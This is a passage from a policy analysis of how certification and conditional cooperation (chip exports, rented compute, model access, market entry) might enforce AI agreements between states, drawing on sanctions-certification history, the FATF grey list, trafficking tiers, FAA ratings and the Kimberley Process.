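The table keeps apart three questions that arguments about these laws often mix up.

| Case | Did the certificate follow the evidence? | Did the target change its conduct? | Did cooperation survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1985–89 | In a literal sense, but it ignored the enrichment | No, it went on enriching | Yes |
| Pakistan, 1990 | Yes | It claimed limits on its uranium work, kept its cores and later tested | Military aid and sales stopped |
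| China, 1998 | Partly, with much weight on new promises | Partly, with stricter export controls before the certificate | It became possible for the first time |
| Russia, 2002 | Yes | No visible change on the disputed weapons | Yes, after delays and with waivers |
| Iran, April and July 2017 | Yes | It was already complying | Yes |
| Iran, October 2017 | No, as far as Iran's conduct was concerned | It stayed within the main limits until 2019 | For seven months, until the United States withdrew |
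| Colombia, 1996–98 | Partly, since politicians and police had very different records | Its police had begun their campaign before the first refusal | Partly, with a waiver in 1998 |
| Colombia, 2025–26 | Record coca and cocaine production supports it | Too early to tell under the new government | Yes, because of waivers |

The cases of Pakistan before 1990 and Iran in October 2017 best support the critics. In both, the president already knew how he wanted to treat the other country and chose the statutory wording that allowed it. Mexico's certification in 1997 looks similar, though the phrase "cooperated fully" was so vague that nobody could prove the certification false.

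Russia is the strongest case against the critics' claim. Bush wanted the programme to continue, and the law was worded loosely enough for him to certify, yet he refused and accepted months of disruption. One can reply that some of his officials distrusted Russia and welcomed the chance to press it about chemical and biological weapons. But if the critics were right, he should still have certified Russia again. China's twelve-year wait also counts partly against the claim, because three administrations gave up exports that American companies wanted to make. For some of that time, however, the evidence and the political risk of trading with China after Tiananmen were both reasons not to certify.

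Colombia and Bolivia in 2026 are weaker counterexamples. Trump found that both friendly governments had failed to comply, but he blamed Colombia's previous government and continued aid to both countries, so he risked very little. The cases still suggest that a president will officially report an unwelcome fact about a friendly government when he can keep its cooperation anyway.

These cases are too few and too different to show how often presidents certify compliance despite contrary evidence, and they support a narrower claim than the critics make. The risk of a misleading certificate was greatest with Pakistan, where the president badly needed the country's cooperation, the law gave him no waiver, and its wording let him avoid the evidence he had. The United States would need China in the same way if the two governments came to depend on each other to contain a dangerous AI system. A president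 in that position would find it hard to announce that China had hidden a training run, and a certifier who worked for him would find it even harder.

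## What losing a certificate has done to states

Even if a president announces that China has hidden a training run, China may lose too little to change its behaviour. Evidence on how states respond to such findings comes from four long-running systems in other fields: the grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, the American tiers for human trafficking, the American ratings of foreign aviation authorities, and the Kimberley Process for rough diamonds.

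A state can respond at three levels: a new law, a change in practice and a reduction in harm. Suppose A stops supplying chips to B because companies in B trained large models without giving notice. B may pass a law that requires notice, its companies may then start giving it, and in time fewer of them may build dangerous models in secret. Real compliance requires a change in behavior, so a state that only passes the law has complied formally. Researchers have measured laws far more often than practice or harm because they can look up the date of a law.

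### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. About five experts review a country's rules, visit for about ten working days and draft a report, which the FATF's members discuss at least 27 weeks later. Three times a year the FATF publishes two lists. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have promised to work with the FATF to fix them. The black list is for countries that do not cooperate, such as North Korea.

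Any harm from grey-listing comes from how banks and investors in other countries react, because the listing itself does not prohibit any transaction. A London bank that handles payments for a bank in a listed country has to check them more closely, and may decide that the business is no longer profitable. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement and argues that it pushes governments to comply. Morse compared listed with unlisted countries and concluded that listing led governments to bring their laws on terrorist financing into line with the FATF's standards.

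The comparison is difficult because listed countries differed from unlisted ones before they were listed. A country without the required law is more likely to be listed and also has more room to improve. Capital flows raise a similar problem. Suppose a country's inflows fell from 10 to 8 per cent of GDP in the year before listing and to 6 per cent in the year after, while an unlisted country's stayed at 10. If the listed country's inflows were already falling by two points a year because investors had noticed its corrupt banks, the listing caused neither the latest two-point fall nor the four-point gap between the countries. Investors who expect a listing may also leave months early, so little changes on the day and the listing's effect looks smaller than it was.

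Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, tried to remove these other influences statistically. Their sample covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, of which the FATF had grey-listed 28. In simplified form, their model is

inflow = *α* × listed + other influences + a constant for each country + error,

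where "listed" is 1 in the quarters around a listing and 0 otherwise, and *α* is the effect they wanted to know. They had 2,842 candidates for the other influences, including interest rates, credit ratings and many combinations. They chose among them with lasso, a method that drops variables that add little:

1. Lasso picked the variables that best predicted capital inflows.
2. It picked the variables that best predicted listing.
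3. An ordinary regression then estimated *α* while holding everything from both steps constant.

The second step matters because a variable that predicts listing can distort the result even if it predicts inflows only weakly.

The estimated fall in inflows around a listing is 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.6 to 10.5. The estimate falls to 4.8 per cent if the period runs from one quarter before the announcement to one quarter after, and rises to 8.2 per cent with four quarters on each side. Its main weakness is that listings make up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. Lasso also cannot correct for unmeasured factors, such as a banking scandal that alarmed both investors and the FATF.

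A later working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found a smaller effect using data on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed. Inflows through banks and capital markets fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. In an economy that produces $25 billion a quarter, that is $325 million to $650 million, compared with $1.9 billion under Kida and Paetzold's estimate.

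To account for anticipation, Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that banks respond to the formal listing as well as to earlier bad news. But quarterly data make it hard to separate the effect of a listing from the effects of other events in the same three months. Their figures also leave out money that moved to informal dealers or digital currencies, so the country's total loss may be smaller.

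When countries left the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This makes wrongly refusing an AI certificate more serious, because a government can resume its own chip shipments the next day but cannot order foreign banks or customers to come back.

Other researchers doubt that the list does much financial damage. Morse had also estimated that listing cut bank inflows by about 15 per cent, but gaps in the data left only ten listed countries in that model. When political scientists later re-ran it with 47 listed countries and 88 that were never listed, the estimated fall shrank to 2 or 3 per cent, which could be chance. They had to drop the control variables to get the larger sample, though dropping them from Morse's own sample had barely changed the result. They also tried a newer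 method that copes better with countries joining the list at different times. It found no clear effect either, but its margin of error ran from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 26 per cent, so it doesn't rule out Morse's estimate.

Interviews with compliance specialists suggest that the effect might be small because banks screen clients against dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed information about individual clients. One more list of countries may therefore add little to what they know. If so, some governments have changed their laws to avoid a loss that would not have happened, though such a threat can still work as long as governments believe it.

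The evidence on how well the FATF's rules work in practice is discouraging. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked firms around the world for financial services in ways that should have aroused suspicion. Mentioning the rules had no significant effect on whether firms followed them, and firms in the leading financial powers were among the worst at following them. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The FATF seems to recognise the problem, because the round of reviews it began in late 2025 gives more weight to whether controls work in practice.

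Neither capital-flow study measured money laundering. A fall in inflows shows how much being on the list hurt a country financially, but not whether criminals stopped laundering money or moved to another bank.

### Trafficking tiers

The US State Department has published a yearly Trafficking in Persons Report since 2001. Governments that meet its minimum standards against human trafficking are in Tier 1. Those that fall short but are making significant efforts are in Tier 2, and those that do neither are in Tier 3. The department uses a watch list within Tier 2 to warn governments that they may drop to Tier 3. A Tier 3 country can lose American aid other than humanitarian and trade-related aid, unless the president waives the penalty.

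Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by number*, asked whether this pressure leads countries to make trafficking a crime. They could compare countries inside and outside the report because the first edition covered only 82. They found that countries were more likely to criminalise trafficking when the report included them and when they were on the watch list. They see this as social pressure, in which a government changes its law partly because a public grade embarrasses it.

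The main weakness is again selection. For several years the State Department included in its report only countries with roughly a hundred or more known victims, and those countries may have had more reason to pass a law anyway. Many countries were also joining a 2000 United Nations protocol that requires its members to criminalise trafficking. The maps in Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy* show how anti-trafficking laws changed between 2001 and 2014, but they cannot separate the report's influence from the protocol's. Kelley and Simmons's watch-list result is harder to explain by the protocol alone, since it compares countries with different grades.

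Enforcement has grown more slowly than the laws have spread. In its reports, the State Department counted about 5,800 trafficking convictions worldwide in 2013 and about 7,100 in 2023, while the number of victims governments identified roughly tripled. That increase could mean that police were looking harder or that there was more trafficking. The totals also don't show what would have happened without the tiers.

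Malaysia's upgrade in 2015 shows how a certifier can reward a law while enforcement gets worse. The State Department put Malaysia in Tier 3 in 2014. Malaysia then amended its anti-trafficking law but convicted only three traffickers that year, down from nine the year before. The State Department moved it up to the watch list anyway. Congress had just restricted fast-track approval for trade agreements with Tier 3 countries, and the Obama administration was negotiating one that included Malaysia. Reuters reported that senior diplomats had overruled the department's trafficking specialists, who opposed the upgrade. The department denied that politics had influenced the decision.

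### Mexico's aviation rating

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign aviation authorities as Category 1 if they meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization and Category 2 if they do not. On 25 May 2021, the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add routes, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021).

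Five days earlier, Mexico had published changes to its civil aviation law in response to the FAA's audit, JD Supra reported. They created a commission to investigate accidents, among other things. Changing the law was not enough for the FAA, which can also fail an authority for lacking trained staff, proper records or sound inspection procedures.

Mexico's transport ministry promised to recover the rating within four months, according to Mexico News Daily, but it took nearly 28. In January 2023 the minister told deputies that 10 of the FAA's 39 findings could not be resolved without further changes in law (Dillon (2023), *Proposed Reforms Put FAA Airspace Evaluation on Pause*). The government had sent those changes to Congress together with a controversial plan to let foreign airlines fly domestic routes. In April the lower house approved the safety changes 470 to 0, with one abstention (Cámara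 de Diputados (2023)).

FAA auditors returned to Mexico in June. Mexican officials answered 316 questions, according to Mexico News Daily's *AMLO predicts ‘good news’ for FAA rating after Buttigieg meetup*. A source at the Mexican authority told Reuters that three minor concerns remained, one of them about medical exams for aviation workers. Madry reports in the same Reuters article that a week after the audit, the regulator announced that it would temporarily accept expired exams. It did this because few centres offered the exams and a backlog had built up, but it was relaxing a requirement the auditors had just examined. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023. Its experts had visited several times to help, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

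The downgrade cost Mexican airlines money, but nobody has established how much. In 2022, Mexico Business News' *Mexico’s Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation* put their losses at about $460 million, and the head of Mexico's air transport chamber later put them at more than $1 billion. Mexican airlines carried 26.5 per cent of passengers between Mexico and the United States in May 2021, 21 per cent in March 2022 and 27.3 per cent in November 2023, according to Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines*. This fall and recovery is hard to attribute to the downgrade alone, because the pandemic was disrupting the market throughout the period. Mexico Business News reports that the airlines' share of all international traffic had already dropped from 31.8 per cent in 2019 to 22.3 per cent in early 2021, before the downgrade, and had risen slightly a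 year later.

Airlines also found ways to adapt. Cranky Flier's *The Handcuffs Are Off, Mexican Airlines Can Grow Again* shows that the number of flights to the United States by the low-cost airline Volaris stopped growing in mid-2021, but the average number of seats on them rose from around 175 before the pandemic to more than 200. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, an airline from a Category 2 country may still start new services if it hires the aircraft and crew from an approved airline.

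Mexico is a single case with no comparison country, but the sequence of events is unusually clear. The FAA named the faults, Mexico changed its law and its regulator, and auditors checked the changes before restoring the rating. This is better evidence of changed practice than the grey-list or trafficking studies provide. It does not show that flying became safer, because neither FAA announcement gives accident figures.

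A study of many countries would not fully solve the comparison problem either. The FAA first assesses a country only when one of its airlines applies to serve the United States, and drops it after two years without activity, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*. The ratings therefore leave out countries whose airlines do not seek to serve the United States, and those countries might well respond differently.

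### Zimbabwe's diamonds

The Kimberley Process began in 2003, after rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. Its members attach a certificate to every shipment of rough diamonds and trade them only with each other. A suspended member therefore loses most of its legal market, which is a harsher penalty than anything Mexico faced.

Members of the Kimberley Process define conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. In late 2008 Zimbabwe's army took control of the Marange diamond fields, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers had killed more than 200 people. Diamonds from Marange did not meet the definition because the soldiers worked for the government.

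The Kimberley Process could still act on smuggling and weak controls, since members must be able to show where their diamonds come from. A review team visited Zimbabwe in mid-2009, found serious violence and smuggling, and recommended suspension. But decisions need consensus, so a few of Zimbabwe's supporters could block suspension. In November 2009 the members instead agreed on a work plan that allowed diamond exports from Marange only with a monitor's approval.

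The members then disagreed for two years about whether Zimbabwe had done enough. They allowed two supervised sales in 2010. In June 2011 the chairman announced that exports could resume, although the United States, the European Union and others said there was no consensus. That November the members agreed to let specified mines export. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped create the scheme, left it the following month.

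The need for consensus did not always protect violators. In 2004 the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could show it had mined or imported, and readmitted it in 2007. Congo had fewer allies than Zimbabwe, but its case was also simpler because members had to compare two quantities rather than decide whether a government's soldiers had committed crimes.

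An AI agreement that covered only companies would leave the same gap for B's army. Deciding by consensus would not help in an agreement between only A and B, because B would have to vote to decertify itself.

### What the effective cases have in common

The table shows what the evidence covers at each level.

| System | New law | Changed practice | Reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Morse finds that listing led to new laws on terrorist financing | Little direct evidence, and tests of firms found weak compliance | The capital-flow studies did not measure money laundering |
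| Trafficking tiers | Kelley and Simmons find that criminalisation became more likely | Convictions have risen slowly, with no comparison group | Victim counts are ambiguous |
| Aviation ratings | Mexico changed its law in 2021 and again in 2023 | FAA auditors accepted the changes in Mexico's oversight | The FAA did not publish a comparison of accidents |
| Kimberley Process | Zimbabwe was already a member with export certificates | Monitors supervised some exports | Violence by government forces was outside the definition |

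The grey list and the aviation ratings share three features. Private companies stand to lose business, so the finding has a cost even if no government imposes a further penalty. The state can learn what it has to fix from an action plan or a set of audit findings. It can regain its standing by fixing those problems, although the money may only partly return.

The first feature seems less important for new laws than for the other levels. Few banks or airlines react to a trafficking grade, but Kelley and Simmons still found an effect on criminalisation. Public embarrassment may be enough to get a bill through parliament. Training inspectors and prosecuting powerful people is much harder, and in Mexico the airlines' losses gave the government a continuing reason to do that harder work.

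Private reactions also solve part of the problem with waivers. A president can promise a friendly government that its aid will continue, but he can't promise that foreign banks will ignore a grey-listing. But he can't adjust how the banks react either, so they may punish a minor fault severely or overlook a serious one.

### Would a major AI power feel the pressure?

Most of the evidence comes from countries that need foreign banks, donors or airports more than those institutions need them. Kida and Paetzold excluded China because of its size and other unusual characteristics. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing countries, and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital. China trades a great deal but restricts capital flows, so those results do not clearly predict how it would be affected.

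The FATF has grey-listed some large economies, including Turkey and South Africa. It has been more cautious with the strongest states. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list when it met later that year. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but did not grey-list the country. Congress passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, which ended most of the reporting, though the law is still in place.

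The United States has downgraded major powers, with mixed effects. The FAA downgraded India in 2014 and restored its rating the following year. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* reports that the agency downgraded Russia in 2022. The United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, so the downgrade had little practical effect. The State Department put China in Tier 3 for trafficking in 2017 and kept it there in every report up to 2024, but China receives so little American aid that the formal penalty hardly matters. In the Kimberley Process, Russia and its supporters blocked members from putting Russian diamonds on the agenda in 2022.

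An AI certificate would therefore need to control access to something a major power cannot easily replace. Advanced chips may qualify, but they give the United States and its partners leverage over China, not the reverse. In all four systems, the pressure came from large markets and fell most heavily on states that depended on them. None is a precedent for China changing US conduct by withholding a certificate.

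## Which AI cooperation can be made conditional

Certification gives a government leverage only if the government can withhold benefits that the other side would miss. For frontier AI, the candidates are chips, rented computing power, access to models, entry to markets and joint safety work. The table compares them for the case where A decertifies B.

| Benefit | Who controls it | How fast A can stop it | Whether A can restore it | Who else pays | How B can replace it |
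|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The governments and companies of the few countries that design and make them | New deliveries within days, delivered chips never | Yes, unless B's buyers have switched suppliers | Chip companies | Its own chips, smuggling, rented chips |
| Rented computing power | The data centre's operator and any government with power over it | Hours | Yes, if the capacity is still free | Operators, often in third countries | Data centres at home |
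| Access to models | The developer and its government | Hours | Within days or weeks | The developer and perhaps its other customers | Rival models, including free ones |
| Entry to markets | The importing government | Weeks or months | Slowly, once buyers have found other suppliers | Importers and consumers | Other markets |
| Joint safety work | Both governments | A day | Meetings quickly, trust slowly | Anyone whom a warning would have protected | Published research and its own tests |

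### Chips

Suppose B has received 200,000 chips a year for three years. Those 600,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 48 days. If A discovers such a run in its first week, withholding the next shipment will not stop it. The lost shipment will affect B later, when its data centres fall behind those of its competitors.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but it does not tie the restrictions to any promise about AI. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to Chinese customers case by case, and has refused to allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling even the licensed H200s. China has both approved and restricted imports of these chips, according to Lawfare. A threat to withhold H200s would therefore put little pressure on China at present.

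Congress may soon add a certificate to this trade. The AI OVERWATCH Act passed a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. By early December it was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as senators introduced it in April, the Commerce Department would have to take four steps before it licensed a sale of advanced data-centre chips to a company from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba:

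1. It sends two congressional committees the proposed licence, including the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions.
2. It certifies that there are verifiable and enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer does not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.
3. It certifies that the sale will not harm the American defence industry, national security or America's lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power.
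4. It waits at least 30 days, or 60 in summer, before issuing the licence.

The bill would also cancel existing licences and ban sales of the most powerful chips outright. Eastland reports that the version for the defence bill would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months.

Each certificate concerns a single buyer and a single sale, so China could declare every training run and report every incident without making a licence any easier to get. The third step is especially hard to satisfy through good conduct, because each shipment narrows America's lead in computing power at least slightly. An official who read the wording strictly could therefore never sign, though a looser reading would allow any modest sale.

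A House version, Representative Brian Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let Congress block a sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The Senate text has no such clause. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted.

Mast's text includes a yearly check, but on American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centres in many other countries without the usual licences. In return, it would have to meet rules on security, customer checks and Chinese ownership, and keep most of its computing power in the United States. Each year it would undergo an audit or submit an attestation. An attestation may be only the company's own statement, which would give officials much weaker evidence than an audit.

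Chips are becoming harder to use as a reward for China. If B loses them whether or not it keeps its promises, *f* in the first section's inequality is close to 1 and the threat of losing them gives B no reason to comply. To offer Blackwell-class chips in return for a clean certificate, an American president would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

China is also replacing American chips. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall column by a former congressman who opposes all three bills, puts Huawei's shipments of AI chips within China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

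The comparison is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures do not show that export controls caused the growth. China has promoted its own chips for other reasons too, and the number of chips shipped does not measure their computing power. The Match Act, another of the three bills, would slow this replacement by compelling American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Dutch company ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, would bear part of the cost.

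The Gulf states make no advanced chips, so a similar threat should have more effect there. In July 2026 the Commerce Department made it possible for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips without a licence, as Hawkins (2026) reported in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*. A rule that took effect on 19 November introduced a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates but exempted transactions involving only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also restored licence requirements for older groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Those groups have long included Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

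The exemption for the Emirates depends on who buys the chips, not on the government's AI policy, but an AI condition could be added without much redesign. The Commerce Department could approve entities for a year at a time and renew the approvals only if the Emirates had kept its commitments.

### Chip exports that depend on a state's laws

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a condition that applies to whole countries. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws that, among other things, require government approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills. Section 4 would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale,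 to any country without "comparable" laws.

The bill would impose an almost total export ban from the day it became law, because probably no other country has all the required laws. The United States does not have them itself. The Secretary of Commerce would enforce the ban, but the bill contains no procedure for judging whether a foreign law is comparable, no schedule for reviewing that decision and no waiver. A country could qualify by passing laws that it never enforced.

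Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that is clearer about who would certify. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield presents the agreement as a non-proliferation treaty for chips that would build on existing export controls.

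This would put most pressure on states that have to import their chips. Read literally, it would also apply to the United States, which gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan. But Taiwan relies on American military support and would be very reluctant to stop the shipments. China would have less to lose each year as its own chips improved.

### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia or Thailand without importing any. The data centre's operator can close the company's account within hours. This would interrupt a training run, which halting chip deliveries could not do. The company could resume the run from its last saved snapshot if it had kept a copy and could find enough chips elsewhere.

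The November rule covers much of this business. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed, or about 750 Nvidia H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take 39 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a century to complete one of 10²⁷.

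Splitting a job among data centres does not avoid the limit if the sites work as a single pool. Ten separate sites with 700 chips each would stay below the limit, but linking them for one large run would exceed it. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products to shoppers.

Suppliers must obtain evidence about the data centre's customers. If the operator will not provide it, officials presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator also needs authorisation to start renting its existing chips to Chinese companies above the limit, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Officials review applications case by case, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days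 to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

A certification regime could use many of these mechanisms. A could license rentals to B's companies for one year, count the chips across linked sites and refuse renewal if B lost its certificate. But many of the data centres are in third countries, whose companies would lose business over a dispute between A and B. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has told those countries it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting. Officials have a great deal of discretion over what counts as tolerating evasion, and a host government might reasonably ask what it has to do to avoid the penalty.

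### Access to models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

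Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said other public models could find the same software flaws. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

Officials first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. They lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had announced that the controls on both models were gone, but two weeks later MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate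 to reduce urgent AI risks* that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

As a penalty, the order was fast and reversible but poorly targeted, because American customers lost the models too. Anthropic also had to work out for itself what had gone wrong. To suspend only B's users, A would need developers to establish beforehand which customers were from B. With a written criterion and a dated finding, the developer or B would also know what to correct.

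A threat to cut off American models would be weak against China, which has little official access to the best ones. Anthropic included no Chinese institution in the programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Triolo's view that offering such access is now "politically radioactive" in the United States. Chinese users also have Chinese models, almost all of which anyone can download. A Chinese threat to cut off models would also be weak, because China cannot take back a model that Americans have already downloaded.

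### Entry to markets

Trager and colleagues proposed that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. Any large importer could do this, whether or not it made chips. Foreign companies want access to both the American and Chinese markets, so the United States and China could each use such a ban to put pressure on the other.

The ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can find an AI assistant in an imported phone, but may have no way of knowing that an uncertified model designed a car's brakes. Importers would have to collect declarations from suppliers several steps back in the supply chain, and many suppliers might not know whether an uncertified model was used. Governments could start with online AI services and products that contain a model, which are easier to identify, and leave out goods that AI helped to design.

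China also has some benefits it can withhold, including access to its market and exports of materials. Nvidia's less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the quarter to October 2026, according to Eastland, although the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Stricter American export controls would reduce the leverage from chip sales, because China cannot threaten to end sales that the United States has already stopped. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and later suspended some of the restrictions in a trade truce.

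### How large a loss has to be

Let *G* be what B gains from a breach, *d* the chance that A detects it, *w* the chance that the certifier then acts, and *L* the loss that follows. The threat deters B when

*G* < *d* × *w* × *L*.

In the first section, *d* was the chance that B would lose cooperation after cheating. Here that chance is *d* × *w*, to separate failing to detect a breach from failing to act on it. If *d* is 0.5, *w* is 0.4 and *L* is 10, the right side is 2, so the threat of a penalty of 10 does not deter a breach worth more than 2. Better sensors would raise *d*, but American presidents' record of issuing certificates and waivers when convenient suggests that *w* can stay low even when the evidence is good.

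*L* also changes over time. If B replaces a fifth of what it still needs from A each year, *L* falls from 10 to about 5.1 after three years, and the threat then deters only breaches worth less than about 1.

The formula leaves out mistakes. If *f* is again the chance that an honest B loses the cooperation, the condition becomes

*G* < (*d* × *w* − *f*) × *L*.

With *f* at 0.1, the right side falls from 2 to 1.

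It also treats the gain and the loss as simultaneous. B may get its model this year and lose its chips two years later, and a government facing a crisis may care little about the later loss. If B's leaders believe that a secret run would give them a decisive military advantage, perhaps no realistic trade penalty would deter them. Damage to B's reputation, or the risk that A would abandon its own commitments, would strengthen deterrence by adding to *L*.

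The formula also assumes that B acts as a single party. But a company may keep most of the profit from a secret run while the rest of the country bears the penalty. B's government would then need domestic punishments strong enough to deter the company.

### Total cut-off or graduated penalties

*L* and *w* also affect each other. A harsher penalty usually costs A more, so its certifier has more reason to avoid imposing it. These invented numbers show how a smaller penalty can deter more, with *d* at 0.5 throughout:

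| Penalty | *L* | *w* | *d* × *w* × *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all cooperation | 10 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Stop half | 5 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Stop a tenth | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Stopping half of the cooperation works slightly better than stopping all of it, because A is much more likely to do it. Stopping a tenth does almost no harm to A but puts almost no pressure on B.

A total cut-off has the advantage of simplicity. Officials do not have to argue about which penalty fits the breach, and B cannot budget for a small one as the price of cheating. But if A stops everything over a late notice, it has nothing left to withhold when B starts a secret run. B would also have little reason to keep admitting inspectors and every reason to replace A's chips. A graduated scale for the invented agreement might look like this:

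| What A finds | What B loses | How B regains it |
|---|---|---|
| B gave notice of a large run a week late | 20,000 of the year's 200,000 chips | It gives every notice on time for three months |
| B left a data centre out of its declaration | 100,000 chips, and any rented computing power above an agreed limit | Inspectors visit the site and complete a new inventory |
| B secretly started a run above the limit | All chip deliveries and rentals | It stops the run, gives up the resulting model and passes six months of extra inspections |

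The right-hand column matters because B will correct a breach only if it expects to benefit. Suppose B loses 4 by correcting the breach and gains 5 if it is readmitted to cooperation. If B thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of readmission, its expected gain is only 2.5, so it will not correct the breach. Published conditions might raise that chance to 90 per cent and the expected gain to 4.5, which is enough to justify the correction. Mexico, for example, could work through a list of faults to recover its aviation rating.

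However, an easy return would weaken the original threat. If B could train a forbidden model, apologise and receive chips again three months later, it might accept the delay. The last row therefore requires B to give up the model as well as stop the run. This is difficult to verify, because B could keep the model by hiding a single copy of the weights. A has a much better chance of denying B the gain if it detects the run before training ends.

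### Whether safety work should stay outside the bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, want the US-Chinese AI dialogue to avoid bargaining, with neither government adopting a safety measure in return for a concession. The agenda would exclude export controls, access to American models and pressure over China's open models. Technical experts would instead compare ways to test models for cyber, weapons and reliability risks and ways to reduce those risks.

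In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for that policy and did not make it depend on the other's compliance. Safety testing can work the same way. If China learns how to stop a model from helping a terrorist build a weapon, Americans benefit even if China has broken a promise about training runs.

Keeping the subjects apart could also protect the talks from trade disputes. A 2024 meeting in Geneva turned to political and trade complaints after the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. The governments have not followed this advice closely, since the first round of the new dialogue took place within trade consultations.

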